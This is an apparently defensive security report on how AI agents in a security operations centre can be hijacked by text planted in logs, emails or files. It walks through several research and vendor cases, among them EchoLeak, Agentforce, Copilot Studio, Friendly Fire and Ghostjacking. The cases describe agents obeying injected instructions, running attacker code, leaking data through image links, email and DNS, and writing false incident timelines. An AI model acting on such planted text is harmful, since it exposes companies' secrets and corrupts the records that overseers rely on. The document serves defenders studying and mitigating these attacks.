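The agents looked after three web applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system. The attacker, an outsider who could use only the applications' public pages, sent requests that were bound to fail. The applications recorded some of the attacker's text with the errors, which also set off the alert that started the agent. The text gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as installing software from a source the attacker controlled, returning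 to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

In 180 trials, the agent chose the attacker's repair about 90% of the time (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone had carried it out, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often systems were harmed. Another model judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

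Requiring an analyst's approval might not prevent this, because the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the diagnosis. An analyst who checked that detail would have found it correct.

The researchers also tried ten cruder attacks, common prompt injections such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, on the combination of application, agent and model that they considered easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified more than half as malicious. Injection detectors look for that kind of text, so they mostly missed the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. The false diagnoses worked by changing the model's assessment of the case, as did the cover stories that led Canale's models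 to close real alerts. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, software sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, then searches the logs for the fields where the marker appears. Once the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors.

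With this defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. The defence had little effect on ordinary repair work. On 12 such tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, though they didn't test any. Their defence would be harder to transfer because it relies on the agent needing little text from outsiders. That was true of the faults they tested, but a security agent often needs such text as evidence. The invented company could still hide some fields from its agent, such as attempted usernames that match no real account, but not the finance laptop's command lines.

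### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, a test that used newer models and a task closer to security work. The researchers added a malicious program, disguised as part of the library's security checks, to a copy of the open-source library geopy. They then asked coding agents to test the library's security.

The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Code, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. Claude Code ran in auto-mode and Codex in auto-review, both of which use an AI classifier to decide which commands can run without a person's approval. With each of the four models, the agent ran the attacker's program on the computer it was running on without asking the user.

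Some agents noticed something was wrong but ran the program anyway. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to the original library. In others, Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models.

AI Now reports repeated successes but no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The researchers stopped once the program ran and didn't try to break out of a restricted environment. They advise against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data, which would rule out most uses of advanced live response by a security agent.

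An agent connected to an EDR differs from a coding agent in ways that could help or hurt the intruder. A coding agent runs commands on the computer where it works, usually with its user's rights, while the invented company's agent would send them to other computers, where they would run as SYSTEM. If an intruder with an ordinary user's rights on the finance laptop persuaded the agent to run his program there, he would gain full control of the laptop. But coding agents routinely run programs from the projects they review, so running one more may seem normal. A security agent has less reason to run a suspicious file on the computer where it found it, and the company can withhold the tool it would need to do so.

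### CrowdStrike's read-only connector

CrowdStrike leaves that tool out of its open-source connector, which lets language-model agents use its Falcon platform. According to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response*, an agent can open a session on a computer and run commands that list files and running programs, display a file, calculate its hash or read the registry. The connector provides no commands for administration or repair. A hijacked agent that had only these tools couldn't run the attacker's program, however convincing the planted text was.

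The credentials may still allow more than the tools do. Most of the connector's live-response tools need only read permissions, but the one that lists files collected during a session needs the "Real time response: WRITE" permission. CrowdStrike's scripting module requires the same permission to check on active responder commands, the tier that includes deleting files and shutting down computers. A hijacked agent couldn't use those commands through the connector, but someone who stole the connector's credentials might be able to. If the company can do without the file list, it should not grant the write permission.

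An agent that can only read can still do harm. A configuration file may contain a password, which the agent could pass on. Reading files also exposes the agent to more of the intruder's text. A log entry may contain only a file name that the intruder chose, but the file can contain pages of false explanation, which might persuade the agent to close the alert.

A hijacked agent can also block responders by keeping live response sessions open. Defender allows only one session per computer, and each user can have five open at once. An agent with only the basic tier could therefore hold sessions on all four domain controllers, and analysts couldn't open their own there until the agent's sessions ended. Idle sessions close after 30 minutes, but the agent could keep them active by listing files. The company can prevent this by limiting the agent to one session at a time and excluding the domain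 controllers.

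## Leaking incident data and secrets

A security agent needs broad read access to investigate, and a hijacked one can pass what it reads to the intruder. A leak doesn't disrupt anyone's work or change any settings, so the SOC may not notice it. If the SOC does notice, it can change leaked passwords, but the intruder will still know whatever else the agent leaked.

### What an intruder wants to know

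An intruder on the finance laptop already has some access and can explore the network himself, but he'll find it much harder to learn whether anyone has noticed him. The table ranks the information the agent can read by how useful it would be to him at that point, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Information | Where the agent finds it | What the intruder gains | How long it stays useful |
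|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the defenders know and plan | Case record, analysts' notes | Which of his footholds are safe, and how much time he has | Hours or days |
| 2. Working credentials | Command lines, sign-in logs | Access to more systems | Until someone changes them |
| 3. Unpatched weaknesses | Vulnerability scans | A way into particular computers | Until someone patches them |
| 4. Mailbox content | Phishing investigations | Sign-in codes, personal details, business secrets | Minutes for a code, years for some secrets |
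| 5. Network layout | EDR and firewall logs | A shorter search for valuable systems | Months |

Credentials usually get into logs by accident. People type a password into the username box, and the sign-in system logs it as the username in a failed attempt. Administrators include passwords in commands, which the EDR software records in full.

Suppose the intruder has access to the finance laptop, a server and a stolen account. The SOC has found only the first two and plans to cut both off at 6 p.m. If he learns this at 4 p.m., he has two hours to use the account to set up another way in. After the SOC cuts off the laptop and server, it may conclude that he has gone.

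Human intruders already look for this information. According to the US government advisory on Scattered Spider, the group searches victims' email and chat for discussion of its intrusion, and its members often join the calls where staff organise the response.

The defenders' plan is also the smallest item in the table. A mailbox can run to gigabytes, but one short sentence, such as "they haven't found the account", can give away the plan. A cap on how much data the agent can send therefore does almost nothing to protect the plan, though it does protect the mailbox.

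### The three conditions for a leak

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together permit a leak: the system can read private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it can send data out. If any one is missing, planted text can't cause a leak.

A security agent meets the first two conditions because its job is to investigate private logs that contain intruders' text. The outward channel is the easiest to remove, because most steps in an investigation are searches of the company's own systems and the agent can write its conclusions in the case record.

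But blocking internet access isn't enough if the intruder is already inside. If he controls the finance employee's account, he can read any chat message or ticket comment that the employee can read. The company therefore has to check who can read each place the agent writes to, including internal ones.

The company can also keep some private data out of the agent's reach. An agent that sorts alerts doesn't need to know when the SOC will cut an intruder off, so responders can keep their plan in a separate record that the agent has no permission to read. An agent that coordinates the response would need the plan, which is a reason to restrict more tightly where it can write.

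### Outbound channels

Each channel has a legitimate use in a SOC, although few agents need all of them.

| Channel | Ordinary task | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests and link previews | Read about an unfamiliar site or a new vulnerability | A short list of permitted sites; no remote images in the agent's output |
| Email and chat | Ask an employee whether she ran a program | Fixed recipients, set wording, plain text |
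| Tickets visible to outsiders | Tell a supplier or customer what to do | Internal notes only, unless a person publishes them |
| File uploads to analysis services | Find out what a suspicious file does | A private service; software that chooses the file |
| Domain lookups | Find the address behind a suspicious domain | Stored records instead of live lookups |
| Shared threat reports | Warn other companies | A person who releases each report |

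An agent can leak data without uploading anything, by requesting a web address that contains the data. Other software may also make the request for it. If the agent writes an image address containing the data into its answer, the analyst's software may request it automatically to display the image. Chat programs that generate link previews also request the addresses in messages automatically.

Turning off web search may not stop leaks through this channel. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how planted text led Rovo, an agent for workplace software, to leak tickets and internal documents despite an organisation-wide control on web searches.

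The company may also be unable to see the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a research attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A planted email led the agent to send inbox data to the attacker, and the researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's EDR software might not record it. A company whose security agent runs on a vendor's servers should ask whether the vendor logs outbound requests and whether customers can restrict them.

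An agent can leak data by email even if it can email only its own user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its user without approval. Those emails could include external images, so data could leak when the user opened a message. The leaked data could include download links that worked without a sign-in, so an attacker could download the files. Sending the emails as plain text would prevent the images from loading.

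Tickets can leak data because one ticket often has several audiences. An agent might write a comment for analysts that the supplier who opened the ticket can also read. If the agent can write only internal notes, a person has to decide what the supplier sees. An agent that works for a security provider might also leak one customer's data to another.

An agent that can upload files for analysis might send the wrong one, such as a configuration file with a password in it. Some public analysis services let subscribers download what others have uploaded. Uploading the right file can also alert an intruder, who may find his own program on such a service and learn that someone has discovered it. Looking up the file's hash first often makes an upload unnecessary. If the agent needs to upload a file, software outside the model can restrict the upload to the file named in the alert.

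A domain lookup can leak data through the domain name, even though its purpose is only to find an address. The query usually reaches a server run by the domain's owner, and the name can have up to 253 characters, so an intruder who owns the domain could receive the SOC's whole plan in a few lookups. An agent that instead consults threat-intelligence companies' records of past lookups doesn't contact the intruder's server.

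Shared threat reports are seldom urgent enough to release automatically. If an intruder or his associate can read a report that lists his addresses, he can learn which ones the SOC has found. A person can hold the report until the intruder is out of the network, or release part of it sooner if other companies are in danger.

Closing one channel can leave others open, as happened with Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce. In September 2025, researchers disclosed that planted text could make it leak customer records through web addresses. Salesforce then restricted those addresses to a trusted list. In April 2026, the security company Capsule disclosed that the agent could also leak records by email, using a tool it was allowed to use. Capsule's chief executive said the company found no limit on how many records the agent would send. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI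 Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce patched the flaw, but VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) cites Capsule's finding that the email channel remained open. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported another set of flaws that let attackers extract customer records through domain lookups.

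### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. If she later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents, text planted in the email could make Copilot put sensitive details into the address of an image. When the image loaded, those details were sent to the attacker.

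In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct from public accounts how three defences failed. Microsoft's injection detector passed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing them. The third defence allowed images to load only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, including the attacker's.

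Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

The repair blocked this route, but Copilot could still read outsiders' text alongside private data. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though this makes its answers less complete. In June 2026, the security company Varonis (2026) disclosed another leak, this time in Copilot's enterprise search. This leak required the victim to click a link, which let the attacker extract emails, security codes and files.

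### The Copilot Studio flaw

Capsule tested an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, that processed forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Anyone who could fill in the form could plant text in a comment field. In the test, the agent treated that text as instructions, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them to an outside address.

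Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still leaked. Data-loss prevention software didn't stop it either, because the agent had used an authorised Outlook action. The agent's permission check worked as designed, as did the one on Hardy's compiler.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the flaw let someone without an account view sensitive information. Customers don't need to do anything further, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The leak VentureBeat describes is from Capsule's testing, though its headline could suggest that the patch failed.

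The patch can't fix what Capsule identified as the root cause, which is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Each company also still has to decide whether its agent should be able to email outsiders. VentureBeat recommends restricting outbound email to the organisation's own domains, which would have stopped this leak even after the agent had followed the planted text.

### Looking for a leak from a security agent

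Neither product is a security agent, and nobody appears to have documented a leak from a hijacked one. The nearest case is an August 2026 demonstration by the security company Tenet, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Tenet planted a fake urgent alert in Datadog, a software monitoring service. When an engineer asked the coding agent Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert, ran the attacker's command and sent out secrets and cloud credentials.

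To plant the alert, an attacker needed a key that companies often leave exposed on their websites. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent was running Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the newest models. Tenet's reported 90% success rate doesn't measure leaks, because it comes from another attack in which the agent changed a website's domain settings.

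A security agent also reads alerts that outsiders can influence, but it would need a similar tool to leak data this way. An agent that can't run commands would have to use another outbound channel.

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist is closer in purpose to a security agent because it summarises cloud logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) found that planted log entries could manipulate the tool, potentially making it misuse connected services or send the user to a phishing page. The finding does not show that data leaked through the tool.

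### Redaction, destination limits and output filters

Redaction removes secrets before the model reads them. Software can replace each password with a consistent label, so the agent can tell that two computers share a password without learning what it is. Redaction protects the secret even if the hijack succeeds and every outbound channel is open. The AIOpsShield defence uses the same kind of replacement on text from outsiders.

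Finding the secrets is the difficult part. Many cloud keys have a recognisable format, but a password that someone typed into a username box can look like any other word. Suppose 20 secrets enter the invented company's logs each day and the software misses 5% of them. That leaves one readable secret a day, so an agent that can search 90 days of logs can reach 90 secrets, although some will no longer work.

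Redaction can't hide everything an intruder wants, because the agent needs some knowledge of the network and the incident to do its job. The model may not protect that information on its own. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents on simulated banking tasks. Most resisted leaking passwords but could still leak other personal data they had seen during the task. Current models may do better, but they may still leak a note about which server the SOC is watching, because it looks even less like a secret than a bank customer's address does.

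A destination allowlist, which permits only named recipients or sites, doesn't depend on recognising secrets. It blocks a password and a containment plan equally well if the intruder can't read anything at the permitted destinations. The failures so far have come from mistakes about what those destinations are:

- In EchoLeak, an approved service would forward requests to sites that weren't approved.
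- In the first Agentforce leak, a domain that attackers could have exploited had expired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.
- In Anthropic's Claude Desktop, the gateway restricting network access accepted a token from the attacker's own environment. Tenet found this flaw, and Anthropic fixed it before Tenet presented its research.

The hypothetical company should therefore list exact addresses instead of whole domains, and leave out any service where an intruder could open an account and collect what the agent sends. It should also regularly check who owns each domain on the list.

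Output filters inspect what the agent is about to send. They can catch a recognisable key or a suspicious link, but an agent can rephrase or encode a secret so that it matches no pattern. A filter also has to be able to stop the message. In the Copilot Studio test, Microsoft's safety system didn't. Reddy and Gujral predict, from reasoning rather than experiments, that strict limits on destinations would stop a leak like EchoLeak and that monitoring for sensitive data would fail.

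The researchers in these cases tested whether a leak was possible and didn't report miss rates for redaction or output filters. The closest figures are for the injection detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tested, which missed most or all of the false diagnoses. But those detectors look for manipulation in what the model reads, so their miss rates can't be used to estimate how often redaction or output filters would miss secrets.

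The company can test its redaction by putting 200 fake passwords and keys into test logs, in the places where real ones turn up, and counting how many reach the model. If ten do, the miss rate for those kinds of secrets is 5%. The company can test its outbound limits by having the agent try to send a harmless marker through every channel it has, including to an ordinary employee's account.

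## Altering the incident record

Besides passing information to an intruder, a hijacked agent can corrupt the company's own records. SOCs often ask agents to write incident summaries, so the agent can do this without deleting anything, by writing a false one. Most people who later rely on that summary never saw the original alert.

### What the record contains and who uses it

Microsoft describes a Sentinel incident as a case file that holds the alerts, the computers and accounts involved, people's comments, and a log of the actions taken. The case file draws on the raw logs, and someone eventually uses the file to write a final report.

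| Part of the record | What it contains | Who relies on it later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Sign-ins, network connections and program starts | Investigators who check the work; courts |
| Collected evidence | Copies of files and memory, saved search results | Outside investigators; courts |
| Notes | What people and agents did, suspected and ruled out | The next shift |
| Timeline | Events in order, from first entry to containment | Recovery staff, lawyers, regulators |
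| Final report | Cause, extent and response | Managers, lawyers, insurers, regulators |

Each step from the logs to the report leaves something out, and few readers of the report go back to the logs. SWGDE's *Requirements for Report Writing in Digital and Multimedia Forensics*, guidance from a working group on digital evidence, says documentation should let other people reproduce an examination and its results, because someone may challenge them in court. *Closing the investigative gap in incident response*, from the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, argues that insurers and regulators now expect proof of what happened as well as confirmation that the affected company contained it.

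### Four kinds of tampering

The permissions below are for Sentinel.

| Tampering | Permission the agent needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False but plausible narrative | Add a comment | Logs that contradict it |
| Selective omission | Add a comment | Alerts and logs missing from the summary |
| Edited or deleted notes and evidence | Edit its own comments; the Contributor role to delete comments | Earlier copies |
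| Shortened retention or deleted logs | Change or delete log tables | Copies kept elsewhere |

An agent that writes notes needs at least the Responder role, because the Reader role can't add comments or update incidents. The Responder role also lets a hijacked agent write a false account or leave facts out, so withholding permission to delete doesn't prevent either.

An agent can block or hide other people's comments by adding its own. Microsoft allows 100 comments per incident, so an agent that used them all would prevent analysts from adding any. Each comment can have 30,000 characters, but Sentinel's searchable table holds only 64 KB per incident and drops the earliest comments first when they exceed that limit. Three very long comments could therefore remove an analyst's early warning from search results, though it would remain in the incident itself.

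Only a comment's author can edit it, and BlinkOps' *Create Or Update Incident Comment* notes that the author can be an application. A hijacked agent therefore couldn't edit an analyst's comments, but it could edit the ones it wrote before the hijack. Deleting any comment requires the Contributor role, which Microsoft recommends for service principals (the identities that software uses) when they do automated management tasks. An administrator who follows this advice for a security agent also lets it delete analysts' comments.

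Changing how long Sentinel keeps its logs requires write permissions on the log workspace and its tables, which an agent that sorts alerts doesn't need. Through the API, someone can cut the period for ordinary searches to as little as four days. If the total retention period stays the same, older entries move to long-term storage, where an investigator needs a special search job to reach them. If someone shortens the total period, Microsoft waits 30 days before removing the data, which gives the company time to notice and reverse the change. A purge is irreversible. Human intruders delete their traces too, and Vectra AI's *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility* cites MITRE's entry for the technique, Indicator Removal.

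### Why a false narrative doesn't stand out

Models make unsupported statements in reports even when nobody has manipulated the models. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues, who found that incident summaries written entirely by models often left out key details and added factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when people took part.

*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in reports written by Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote one report for each of two phones, using prepared evidence. The researchers checked the 612 claims in the six reports against that evidence. These included 424 supported claims, 163 unsupported claims and four that contradicted the evidence.

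One phone was a stress test because the researchers had ruled that its evidence contained nothing to report. The models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. On the other phone, about 23% of claims (125 of 547) were unsupported, even though all three models included all 27 facts the researchers were looking for. Six reports on phones can't establish an error rate for security agents, but accidental errors like these can hide a planted one, just as mistakenly closed alerts can hide one closed on purpose.

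Repeated summarising can also make a doubtful claim look firmer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which agents merged their stored notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the merged notes kept a claim but lost its source's limits on using it. In a SOC, "the user says IT approved this program" could become "approved program" in the same way.

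### A wrong time of first entry

Suppose an intruder signs in to the example company's finance laptop on 1 June with a stolen password. On 5 June he copies staff records from a file server. The EDR software raises its first alert on 11 June, when the word processor starts a command shell. Planted text leads the agent to write that the intruder first got in on 11 June. The date is believable because it matches the alert, and every later event in the agent's timeline is genuine.

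| Decision | With the correct date | With the false date |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start the log search | 1 June | 11 June |
| Computers to rebuild | 20, including the file server | 6 laptops |
| Backup to restore | 31 May | 10 June, with the intruder's program in it |
| People to notify | 3,000 current and former staff | Nobody |

The other three mistakes follow from the search. Analysts look for the intruder's activity from 11 June onwards and find six laptops, so they leave 14 other affected computers in use. They restore the rebuilt laptops from the last backup before the supposed entry, which puts his program back on them. Nobody asks what he copied from the file server, because it isn't on the list of affected computers.

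The company's lawyers then use the same date. If the company's insurance policy began on 8 June, the whole intrusion appears to fall within the period of cover, and the company unknowingly makes a false claim. If someone later discovers the theft of staff records, the company will have to explain to a regulator why it told nobody.

By then the date may have been copied from the agent's note into the shift handover, the final report and the letter to the insurer. A reader could mistake the matching dates for independent confirmation.

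An analyst could find the mistake by searching all the available logs for the stolen account instead of starting from the agent's date, but only while the company still has the relevant entries. If it keeps logs for 90 days, the entries from 1 June expire on 30 August. The evidence against the false date is then gone, even though the agent never had permission to delete logs.

### What each protection proves

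| Protection | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Nobody changed or deleted an entry by ordinary means | Whether the entry was true |
| Chained hashes | The entries and their order are the same as when software hashed them | Whether they were true |
| Copies outside the agent's reach | What an entry contained when the system copied it | Whether it was true or complete |
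| Separate fields for agent and human text | Which of them entered a statement | Whether a person checked it |
| Links to raw events | Which event a claim relies on | Whether the summary left out other events |

Azure Monitor, which stores Sentinel's logs, is append-only but allows data to be deleted for legal compliance. Microsoft advises customers to put a lock on the workspace, which blocks purges, table deletions and changes to retention, but an administrator can remove the lock. For complete protection, Microsoft recommends exporting the data to immutable storage, where it can't be changed or deleted. The agent's credentials should have no access to that storage and no right to stop the export. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and SANS, who want backups kept out of reach of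 the agent's credentials.

Chained hashes make changes visible. Software hashes the first note, then hashes each later note together with the previous hash:

**hash of note n = H(hash of note n − 1, text of note n)**

If someone edits the third note, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But someone who can rewrite the whole store can recalculate every hash, or cut off the last few notes, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can detect both by regularly sending the newest hash to a separate system. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store.

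Writing these records takes little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, a record took up 524 bytes on average, and the software typically wrote one in less than a tenth of a millisecond. If the invented company recorded 20 entries for each of its 1,000 daily alerts, it would store about 10 MB a day.

Hashing shows that a note hasn't changed since it was hashed, not that the note was true. If the agent writes the false date "11 June" and software hashes the note a second later, the hash chain preserves the false date. A reader who sees that the note passed an integrity check might trust the date more.

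Keeping the agent's statements and the analysts' in separate fields helps the SOC set aside only the agent's after a hijack. EC-Council's *Incident Response Template AI Aware IR Framework* (2026) lists automated actions separately from those an analyst approved, and has a place to record what role AI played. Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks* describes a more cautious approach in the company's forensic software, which first gave models read-only access so that their text stayed outside the case data. A later version let them write limited entries, each marked "[AI]".

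Software should add such a mark based on which account wrote the entry, because if the model adds it, planted text could lead the model to leave it out. Even then, the mark is lost when an analyst pastes the agent's summary into her own comment.

Links also need checking. In the phone study, Gemini gave 168 of the 189 valid citations the researchers required, and Qwen gave 145. Llama gave none of its required 135.

 

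*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that gives each piece of evidence a fixed identifier linking it to its source, but the system correctly merged only 24 of 26 combined records.

The identifier should come from the SIEM, not from text the model has read. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a check that trusted source names inside a tool's output. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

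A valid link to the 11 June alert wouldn't expose the false date, because the alert did happen. Calling it the intruder's first activity implies that nothing happened earlier, which no single event can support. The agent should have to link such a claim to a search and the dates it covered. A reviewer could then see that nobody had searched records from before 11 June. To catch other omissions, software can list every alert on the affected computers and mark those the summary doesn't cite.

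### Guidance and rules of evidence

The US standards agency NIST published its current incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), in 2025. The guide builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's entry on investigation records, reproduced in Cloudaware's *RS.AN-06*, calls for responders to record their actions and make the record immutable, and for the incident lead to preserve the integrity of the documentation and its sources.

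Neither duty was written with an agent's notes in mind. Nelson (2026) noted in a May presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that the guide "does not presume adoption of AI on defender side". The SANS Institute offers frameworks for using AI in forensics and incident response, which keep people accountable for the findings. According to Sleuth Kit Labs, the forensic framework rates AI as recommended, optional or never appropriate for each phase of an investigation, and recommends it for triage.

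US courts have no settled rule for admitting an AI agent's conclusions as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, and it covers AI output that an expert relies on. It doesn't clearly apply when a witness without expertise presents the output (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). For example, law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (cited in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

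Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 707 to fill this gap. The rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. In May the committee chose to study the draft further instead of recommending it, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Ontario is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

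Under a rule like the draft, an expert would struggle to defend a timeline written by an agent that an intruder could have influenced that day. If the company still has the raw logs, an investigator could instead rebuild the timeline from them and testify about her own work.

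## A hijacked agent compared with a stolen analyst account

Analysts already hold most of the permissions a security agent needs, and intruders stole analysts' accounts before any agent existed. An intruder who wants to isolate the invented company's domain controllers can steal an account from one of its six analysts. Adding an agent gives him the second option of hijacking it. The two methods differ in the effort they require and in their weaknesses.

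| | Stolen analyst account | Hijacked agent | Usually better for the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Deceive staff or buy credentials | Get text into something the agent reads | Agent |
| Sign-in checks | Password, second factor, location, device | None for him to pass | Agent |
| Reliability | Works until someone intervenes | The model may ignore, misread or report the text | Account |
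| Feedback | He sees each result | He often sees nothing | Account |
| Speed | Seconds, at a time he chooses | Seconds or minutes after the agent reads the text | Account, slightly |
| Working hours | Activity at night may look odd | The agent works at all hours | Agent |
| Range of actions | Everything the role allows, plus email and chat | Only what the agent's tools expose | Account |
| Traces | Unfamiliar sign-ins | Planted text, but ordinary-looking actions | Agent |
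| How access ends | The SOC disables the account and revokes its sessions | The agent finishes the case, or the SOC stops it | Account |

### Getting in

Microsoft's 2023 profile of Octo Tempest shows how much work it can take to steal an account. The group researches a company's staff, then phones the help desk pretending to be one of them, imitating how that person speaks. The caller asks for a password reset or a new second factor. The group also buys passwords and session tokens from other criminals, sends text messages that link to fake sign-in pages, and takes over phone numbers to reset passwords. In rare cases it has threatened employees with violence to get their credentials.

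An intruder already on the finance laptop can reach the agent much more easily, by setting off an alert. If the agent reads emails that staff report as phishing, he can reach it from outside with one email. Writing text that hijacks the agent is harder, because he probably doesn't know which model it runs or what instructions the company gave it. He could practise on a copy of the same product if he can get one, but it may behave differently.

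An attacker with a stolen password also has to get past the identity platform. Microsoft lists three alerts that commonly appear during an Octo Tempest intrusion: a sign-in from somewhere the user couldn't have travelled to in time, a sign-in with unfamiliar properties, and an unusual session token. Hijacking an agent wouldn't trigger any of these, because the agent signs in as it always does. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a Korean lawyer, argues in a column on attacks through companies' own AI that a company therefore has to check both who signed in and whether what they are doing is permitted work.

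Intruders can get around sign-in checks too. Octo Tempest reuses stolen session tokens that already record a completed second factor, so the identity platform may not require another. This reduces the hijacked agent's advantage over a stolen analyst account.

Time-limited permissions again widen the difference between a hijacked agent and a stolen analyst account. Microsoft recommends that people activate critical roles only when they need them, confirm each activation with a second factor, and lose the role after a set time. An intruder who steals an analyst's session at 3 a.m. might then be unable to isolate anything without passing another check. The agent has to work at that hour, so its permissions are probably already active.

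### Controlling what happens

An intruder with a stolen analyst account selects a computer and the EDR service isolates it. If he picks the wrong one, he sees his mistake and tries again. Planting text for the agent to read gives him less control, because the model may ignore the text, isolate the wrong computer or describe the text to an analyst. The best current models resist most single attempts, and Canale's experiment suggests that a failed attempt can expose an intrusion the SOC might otherwise have missed.

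An intruder who hijacks the agent may also never learn what it did. He loses his connection if the agent isolates the laptop he is using, and he can check whether it disabled an account by trying to sign in. But he can't see whether it closed an alert. If nobody seems to respond, the agent may have closed the alert, or analysts may have found him and be watching. An intruder with an analyst's account can open the case to find out.

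This matters most for plans with several steps. Suppose an intruder wants to isolate the backup server, lock out the responders and then start ransomware that he has already installed. If planted text worked 80% of the time, a generous estimate, the agent would complete the first two steps 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). He might start the ransomware without knowing that the responders could still sign in.

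The two differ less in speed. The agent can send a request within seconds of reading the text, but it has to reach the alert first, and Google's triage agent waits five minutes by default before it starts. An intruder with a stolen account can act immediately and, if the account allows scripting, can work through a long list of computers about as fast as an agent.

### Being noticed and shut out

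An analyst who works 40 hours a week should be inactive 76% of the time. If her account starts disabling users at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a colleague or an automated monitor may question it. The agent is expected to work at any hour, so the timing of its actions would not look suspicious.

Colleagues can also phone the analyst. If she says she didn't disable those users, the SOC has good reason to think someone else is using her account. Asking the agent is much less useful, because its answer may repeat the false information that misled it.

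A stolen analyst account often leaves sign-ins from an unfamiliar address or device, which help investigators separate the intruder's actions from the analyst's. A hijacked agent leaves no such sign-ins, but the planted text usually remains in the logs, where investigators can find it once they suspect the agent.

In July 2025, Microsoft said that Defender's automatic attack disruption disables an account Octo Tempest has used and revokes its sessions. It also told SOCs to keep investigating afterwards. This matters because an intruder who has registered their own second factor or altered the sign-in system, as Octo Tempest does, can stay in the network after losing the first account.

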